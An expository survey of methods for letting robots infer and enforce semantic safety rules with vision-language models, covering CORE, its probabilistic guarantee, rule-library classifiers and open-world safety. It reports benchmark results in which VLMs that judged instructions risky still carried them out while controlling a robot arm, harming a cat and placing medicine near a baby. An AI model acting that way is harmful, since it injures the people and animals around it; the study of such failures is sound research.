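A robot can locate a hidden obstacle from its teammate's detour because it already knows that the obstacle is a circle and only has to find the centre. A delivery robot entering an unfamiliar hospital doesn't know what form its constraints will take. It has to stay off a wet floor, leave room around people and keep out of an area behind a row of cones, and in the next building the rules will be different. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from the home, such as not handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old and not leaving a blanket on a space heater. It concludes that "enumerating the long tail of semantic constraints is infeasible".

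Here the designer doesn't know the index set $Y$ from the earlier sections, so the robot has to work out from its camera which constraints exist. SI-CRL and EPO, by contrast, can search $Y$ for violations because someone has written down a cost for every index. Several recent systems use a vision-language model (VLM) to identify the constraints. A VLM is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text.

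A robot that infers safety rules with a vision-language model (VLM) can break a rule for three reasons. The VLM may never propose the rule. The system may put the rule in the wrong place, for example a metre to the left of a wet patch. Or the controller may drive the robot over the boundary even though the rule and its location are right. A correct controller prevents only the third error.

### From a camera image to a boundary

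CORE, a safety system for mobile robots from February 2026, starts without a map or a list of rules. While the robot drives, CORE repeats three steps:

1. A VLM examines the latest camera image and writes down which regions are safe and which are unsafe.
2. CORE finds those regions in the image and transfers them to a map of the robot's surroundings.
3. A controller changes the robot's planned velocity as little as possible to keep it out of the unsafe regions.

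The VLM has to express its rules with four operators:

| Operator | Region it marks | Use |
|---|---|---|
| ON(floor) | The surface itself | Surfaces meant for travel, such as a pavement |
| NEAR(table) | The object itself | Solid obstacles |
| AROUND(forklift) | The object and a margin around it | Hazards, and people who need space |
| BETWEEN(cone) | The area spanned by several objects of one kind | Barriers such as a row of cones |

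The prompt explains when to use each operator but does not list the hazards to look for. For instance, it describes a barrier as objects arranged to signal "Do Not Enter", and the VLM must recognise that a row of cones fits that description. The VLM must also briefly justify its decisions before writing the rules. On 100 test images, it got 91% of the safe regions and 85% of the unsafe ones right. Without the written justification, the figures fell to 61% and 77%.

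In the second step, a segmentation model outlines each object that the rules mention, and a depth camera measures how far away it is. A pixel $u$ columns from the left edge of the image, at depth $d$, lies a distance

$$x = \frac{d\,(u-c_x)}{f_x}$$

to the right of the camera, where $c_x$ is the central column and $f_x$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. With the simulated camera's focal length of 275, a cone 100 columns right of centre and 5 m away is therefore 1.8 m to the right. CORE records the result on a grid of 20 cm cells.

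The margin for AROUND is a fixed number of pixels, so its width in metres depends on the viewing distance. CORE widens the object's outline with a 50-pixel kernel, which adds about 25 pixels on each side. By the formula above, that is 0.64 m for a forklift 7 m away but only 0.27 m for one 3 m away, although both are equally dangerous.

The third step works like Nguyen and colleagues' safety filter, with a function $h$ that is positive in the safe area and zero on its boundary. The new velocity must satisfy

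$$\dot h \ge -0.25\,h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes. If $h$ is the distance to the boundary in metres, a robot 1 m away may approach at no more than 0.25 m/s, and the permitted speed shrinks to zero as it gets closer. CORE's model of the robot assumes that velocity commands take effect at once. This is reasonable at CORE's top speed of 0.35 m/s, where a robot that brakes at 1 m/s² stops within 6 cm. CORE's developers acknowledge that high-speed driving would require a better model.

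### Sixty simulated runs and thirty real ones

CORE's developers tested it in simulations of a warehouse, a hospital and an outdoor residential area. Each environment had two safe tasks, where the robot's planned route broke no rule, and two unsafe ones. The unsafe routes led behind a row of cones, within a metre of a working forklift, past a wet-floor sign, too close to a person, over a kerb instead of up the ramp, and across a lawn. The developers ran each task five times, for a total of 60 runs. CORE succeeded in a safe task if it let the robot through, and in an unsafe one if it prevented the violation.

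| Method | Source of the rules | Safe tasks | Unsafe tasks | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | The true rules, supplied in advance | 100% | 96.6% | 98.3% |
| CORE | A VLM that sees the surroundings | 96.6% | 93.3% | 95.0% |
| No context | A language model, before the robot sees anything | 93.3% | 16.6% | 55.0% |
| Geometric | None, only obstacle avoidance | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |

All four methods used the same type of controller, and none of the failures happened because a controller didn't enforce its rules. The geometric method enforced its one rule perfectly but prevented none of the 30 violations.

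CORE failed in three runs. In two, the VLM did not propose the necessary rule in time. In one of these, it correctly listed a bin and a table as obstacles but wrote that there were no hazards, although a wet-floor sign was in view. In the third run, noise in the depth measurements put a nonexistent obstacle on the map and blocked a safe route. CORE and the oracle differed by two runs, which is too small a gap to mean much. The 30 unsafe runs repeated only six tasks, so they may not be independent. Even if they were, 28 successes would be compatible with a true failure rate between about 1% and 22%.

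The "no context" method used a generic list of things to avoid, like "hazard indicators", and worked only for obvious cases such as prominent signs. The oracle is a list written by someone who knows the building, and it shows that such a list can work very well. CORE is useful mainly in places that nobody has described beforehand.

The developers then ran CORE on Spot, a four-legged robot, in a laboratory with people, desks and hazard signs. It succeeded in 13 of 15 safe runs and 13 of 15 unsafe ones. One of the four failures came from a rule that was too strict, and the others came from misplaced regions or misidentified objects. Again, the controller caused none of the failures. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues point out in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) that even a reliable filter cannot guard against a danger that its rules leave out.

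### What the 90% guarantee assumes

CORE comes with a theorem that bounds the probability that the robot ever enters an unsafe region it has not detected. Let $r$ be the distance to the nearest such region. The proof follows the quantity

$$\frac{c}{r+\ell},$$

where $c$ and $\ell$ are positive constants. This quantity grows as the robot approaches the region and reaches $c/\ell$ on contact. With the developers' values, $c = 1$ and $\ell = 0.1$, it is 0.24 at a distance of 4 m and 10 on contact. If a quantity that is never negative averages at most 1, it can reach 10 at most 10% of the time. The robot therefore has to gather enough images, or drive slowly enough, to keep the average at or below 1.

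In general, the theorem guarantees a risk of at most $\delta$ if the average stays at or below $c(\delta-\gamma)/\ell$. It assumes that each new image reveals an unsafe region at distance $r$ with at least a known probability, however often the VLM has missed it before. The term $\gamma$ is the share of situations in which this assumption about the robot's perception fails.

The developers took the VLM's 85% success rate on unsafe regions and lowered it to 75% as a precaution. At 0.35 m/s, the robot needs 11.4 seconds to cover 4 m. They assumed that the VLM takes about three seconds per image, which leaves time for three images. The chance of missing a region in all three is then

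$$0.25^3 \approx 1.6\%.$$

This is well within the 10% risk they certify. In their measurements, the VLM took 4.4 seconds on average, which leaves time for only two images and raises the chance to 6.3%.

The multiplication is valid only if the misses are independent, which they probably aren't. Successive images show the same sign from almost the same angle, and a VLM that overlooks it once is more likely to overlook it again. In the worst case, the VLM always recognises some kinds of hazard and never recognises others. Extra images of an unrecognisable hazard then don't help, and the developers calculate that the guarantee falls from 90% to 75%. The allowance $\gamma$ is meant to cover such cases, but the 90% certificate is calculated with $\gamma = 0$.

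Long journeys are another difficulty. To cover a whole journey, the proof uses Ville's inequality, which requires that the quantity never rise on average from one step to the next. That requirement is hard to meet when the robot keeps encountering new hazards. If the robot has an independent 1.6% chance of missing each of seven hazards on its route, its chance of missing at least one exceeds 10%.

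The 85% also measures only whether the VLM writes the right rule. On the real robot, the more common problem was that CORE put the region in the wrong place.

Conformal prediction, which Feldman and colleagues used to set the range of their stop-button alarms, does not require a model of how detection depends on distance. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses it to cap a monitor's probability of missing an unsafe trajectory at a chosen level. The monitor needs labelled examples from the same distribution as the situations it will meet, which a robot in a new kind of building does not have. *CoSMO* (2026) instead keeps calibrating while the robot works, using expert feedback that may arrive late, and adds new categories of hazard as the robot encounters them. Over 2,195 simulated indoor episodes, it reduced collisions with hazards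 of this kind by 61.6% compared with a method that uses only geometry.

### Recognising a hazard only when asked

CORE's VLM dates from 2025 and is small compared with today's best models. A stronger model would presumably miss fewer wet-floor signs, but Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Look Before You Jump In* that much more capable models still overlook hazards when they control a robot. The researchers had twelve VLMs control a simulated robot arm in 91 hazardous household scenes. In one scene, a cat sat in the path of a microwave door that the model was told to close. None of the tasks could be completed safely, so the right response was to refuse.

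When Chang and colleagues asked twelve models whether each instruction was risky in the given scene, ten labeled more than 87% of the instructions risky. When the models received the same instructions while controlling the robot arm, only Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon refused in more than 70% of episodes. Across all twelve models, 37% of these episodes ended in harm. For example, GPT-6 Astra labeled closing the microwave risky, but when it controlled the arm, it closed the door and hit the cat.

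Chang and colleagues sorted the 1,224 harmful episodes by the short notes that the models wrote as they acted:

| What the model's notes contain | Share of harmful episodes |
|---|---|
| No mention of the victim or of the hazard as a hazard | 48.7% |
| A mistake about them, such as calling a lit stove off | 8.7% |
| A correct mention, but no sign of seeing a danger | 26.2% |
| Awareness of a danger, but the model goes ahead | 16.3% |

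In most of these episodes, then, the models seem not to have considered the rule. The notes are imperfect evidence, because the models wrote them after choosing their actions and may have left out things they noticed. However, asking the models to reason before acting barely changed the rate of harm. Reminding them that the people and animals in the images were living beings reduced it from 37% to 30%.

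These results favour CORE's practice of querying the model about hazards in a separate step rather than relying on it to account for them while it drives, but nobody has compared the two approaches directly on the same robot. Separate checks also have limits. *HazardArena* (2026) tested a VLM as a safety layer for robot policies and found that the layer shared the VLM's blind spots.

Poisoning was the hardest category. The models refused only 7% of poisoning tasks, such as placing medicine within a baby's reach, and 61% of these episodes ended in harm. Claude Fable 5.2 once put medicine next to a baby while noting that it was "staying clear of the baby". Its rule about the baby did not address the danger of poisoning.

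CORE could easily make a similar mistake, because its operators describe where the robot may go, not what it may put down there. Its prompt also leaves out the task, so a person's desk gets the same rules whether the robot is carrying papers or an open cup of coffee. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the VLM the task as well as the image. The VLM first decides whether to reject the task. If it accepts, it names pairs of objects that could endanger each other and the arrangements to avoid. The system then builds a three-dimensional map of the risk to steer the arm.

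### A library of written rules

A robot can look up safety rules in a library instead of inventing them for every image. In *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) store rules as sentences in a "constraint space". Their benchmark has 93 rules for tabletop tasks in homes, kitchens, offices and laboratories. Only a few apply to any one task, and comparing their wording with the task's is a poor way to find them. For example, a rule about keeping liquids away from electronics sounds relevant whenever a robot moves a glass of water, but it matters only if a device such as a laptop is nearby.

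Wu and colleagues therefore train a classifier. A VLM first describes the scene in words, and a text encoder turns the task and description into a list of 1,024 numbers. It does the same for each rule. One small network then converts every rule into a point $x$ in a 512-dimensional space, and another converts the task and scene into a flat boundary through that space, with direction $w$ and offset $b$. The rule applies if its point is on the positive side:

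$$w^\top x + b > 0.$$

The training data are 50 scenes in which people marked the applicable rules. If 3 of the 93 rules apply to a scene, a classifier that always answers "no" is right about 97% of the rules and useless for safety. To prevent this, the training loss gives extra weight to the rules that apply:

$$-\sum_i \Big[\tfrac{N^-}{N^+}\,y_i\log s_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-s_i)\Big].$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if rule $i$ applies and 0 if it doesn't, and $s_i$ is the classifier's score for that rule, between 0 and 1. $N^+$ and $N^-$ are the numbers of rules that do and do not apply. If 3 rules apply and 90 do not, each applicable rule counts 30 times as much as an inapplicable one.

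Wu and colleagues tested the classifier on 50 new scenes with three tasks each. For comparison, they retrieved the same number of rules by similarity of meaning.

| Measure, over 150 new tasks | Classifier | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicable rules found | 37.5% | 24.3% |
| Share of selected rules that apply | 40.2% | 26.1% |
| Tasks with exactly the right set of rules | 2.7% | 0% |

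The classifier is clearly better than similarity, but it still misses more than 60% of the applicable rules. Lowering its threshold would find more of them, but also more irrelevant ones. The library has only 93 short rules, so the designer could also put all of them in the planner's prompt and have a capable model identify the relevant ones. Wu and colleagues did not compare their classifier with this simpler method, which would become impractical only for a much larger library.

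The system also has a Safety Inspector, another VLM that checks each plan against the image before the robot moves. If the plan is unsafe, the Inspector writes out the full set of applicable rules, including any that the library lacks, and the planner tries again. After three failures, the robot calls a person. On 30 new scenes, the best of three Inspectors judged 97.7% of the plans correctly and restored 98% of the missing rules, but its complete correction matched the expected one in only 67% of cases. The accuracy figure also does not separate the dangerous errors, in which the Inspector approved an unsafe plan, from those in which it blocked a safe one.

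As the system works, Wu and colleagues also use corrections approved by another VLM to retrain the classifier and the Inspector and to add new rules to the library. They tested this on five successive groups of ten scenes, starting with an untrained classifier and Inspector. A person judged the final plan both safe and complete in three scenes of the first group, then in four, two, two and five. With so few scenes, this is weak evidence of improvement. The classifier found its highest share of the applicable rules, 46%, in the third group, where only two plans passed, so better rule selection did not reliably lead to better plans.

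In two demonstrations on a real robot, the rules changed the plan. When asked to put a ball in a brush pot, the robot first moved a nearby bottle out of the way. Before placing a roll of tape on a shelf, it put away a pair of scissors. But the rules affect only the plan. Wu and colleagues note that their method does not replace collision avoidance or control of the arm's motion, so it does not prevent the arm from breaking a rule that the plan follows.

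### Why fixed lists fail in homes

Tsai and colleagues argue that a household robot needs "open-world safety", meaning that its protections must work in situations that played no part in its development, even when it can't complete its task. Their paper contains no new experiments and relies mainly on examples. In one, a robot has to move a desk lamp whose cord is looped around a glass pitcher near the table's edge. Moving the lamp would pull the pitcher to the floor, even though the robot has handled lamps and pitchers before and its arm would not touch the pitcher.

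The hazard comes from how the lamp, the cord and the pitcher are connected. A list of dangerous objects would not help, because none of them is dangerous on its own. A home with 100 kinds of objects has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three, and each group can be arranged in many ways. A general rule such as "do not break the pitcher" covers all these arrangements, but the robot must still work out what the rule requires in each one.

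Sometimes the robot can't discover this from the current image. In another of Tsai and colleagues' examples, a robot wipes up paint with a dark cloth, and somebody interrupts it while it is rinsing the cloth. Later it has to wipe a light-coloured chair. The folded cloth looks the same whether or not it still contains paint, so a system like CORE, which derives its rules from camera images, has no basis for forbidding the cloth.

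Tsai and colleagues propose a memory that links each restriction to a particular object and to the evidence needed to lift it. To lift the restriction on the cloth, the robot would have to check the cloth, wash it again or ask. Starting to rinse it would not be enough, nor would a record marked "cleaned". When part of the current scene is hidden, as with the lamp, the robot should look from another angle and leave the lamp alone if it still can't tell.

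They would also give the robot the safety requirement and the task as separate inputs. A homeowner could then close a room to the robot, and a guest's request to fetch something from that room would not change the rule. Most current robot models receive both as ordinary text and have no dependable way to tell which has authority. It is an open question whether a trained model would keep the two separate when instructions conflict.

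### Enforcing one rule without breaking another

A controller that enforces one rule correctly can still cause harm, because controllers usually enforce rules by stopping the robot. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment with a robot arm carrying water. When the controller did not account for the liquid, the arm stopped in 0.73 seconds, but the water tilted by 22 degrees and spilled. Accounting for the liquid increased the stopping time to 0.87 seconds but reduced the tilt to 5 degrees.

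At 1 m/s with steady braking, the gentler stop takes about 7 cm more, so a robot with a full cup must start braking earlier than it would with an empty one. In the previous section's terms, the load enlarges the backward reachable tube. If the robot keeps its usual safety distance after someone fills the cup, it may be unable to stop without either hitting a person or spilling hot coffee on them.

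Tsai and colleagues call this a loss of "protection viability", meaning that the rule is right but the robot can no longer obey it. Slow VLMs make this more likely, since a robot moving at CORE's top speed covers 1.5 m while the VLM processes one image. Tsai and colleagues suggest leaving urgent reactions to a faster layer that has the current rules. Sinha and colleagues warn that when a robot is split into layers, mismatches in timing or in how the layers represent the scene can produce unsafe behaviour that neither layer would produce alone.

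Predicting hazards gives a robot more time to react. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (Kim, Fradi and colleagues, 2026) uses a VLM to forecast physical events, such as a fixture falling or an object losing its support, and a motion model to calculate where the objects will go. The controller then changes the robot's motion so that a backup manoeuvre always remains possible. In simulations of a four-legged robot, 99.3% of episodes were safe, compared with 43.3% for a controller that differed mainly in using only the obstacles' current positions.

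Tsai and colleagues propose paired tests to find out which error a robot makes. In the lamp example, the request and the positions of the lamp and pitcher would stay the same while the path of the cord changed. A robot that moves the lamp the same way both times has missed the connection. If it represents the connection and still pulls the pitcher over, the fault lies in its prediction or its control.

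These tests would score safety separately from task success, so that a robot that leaves the lamp where it is and asks for help gets credit for protecting the pitcher. They also need scenes where nothing is wrong. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-VL-235B caused harm in only 3% of hazardous episodes, the lowest share among the twelve VLMs, but it also refused in just 3% and failed to do what it was told in the remaining 94%.
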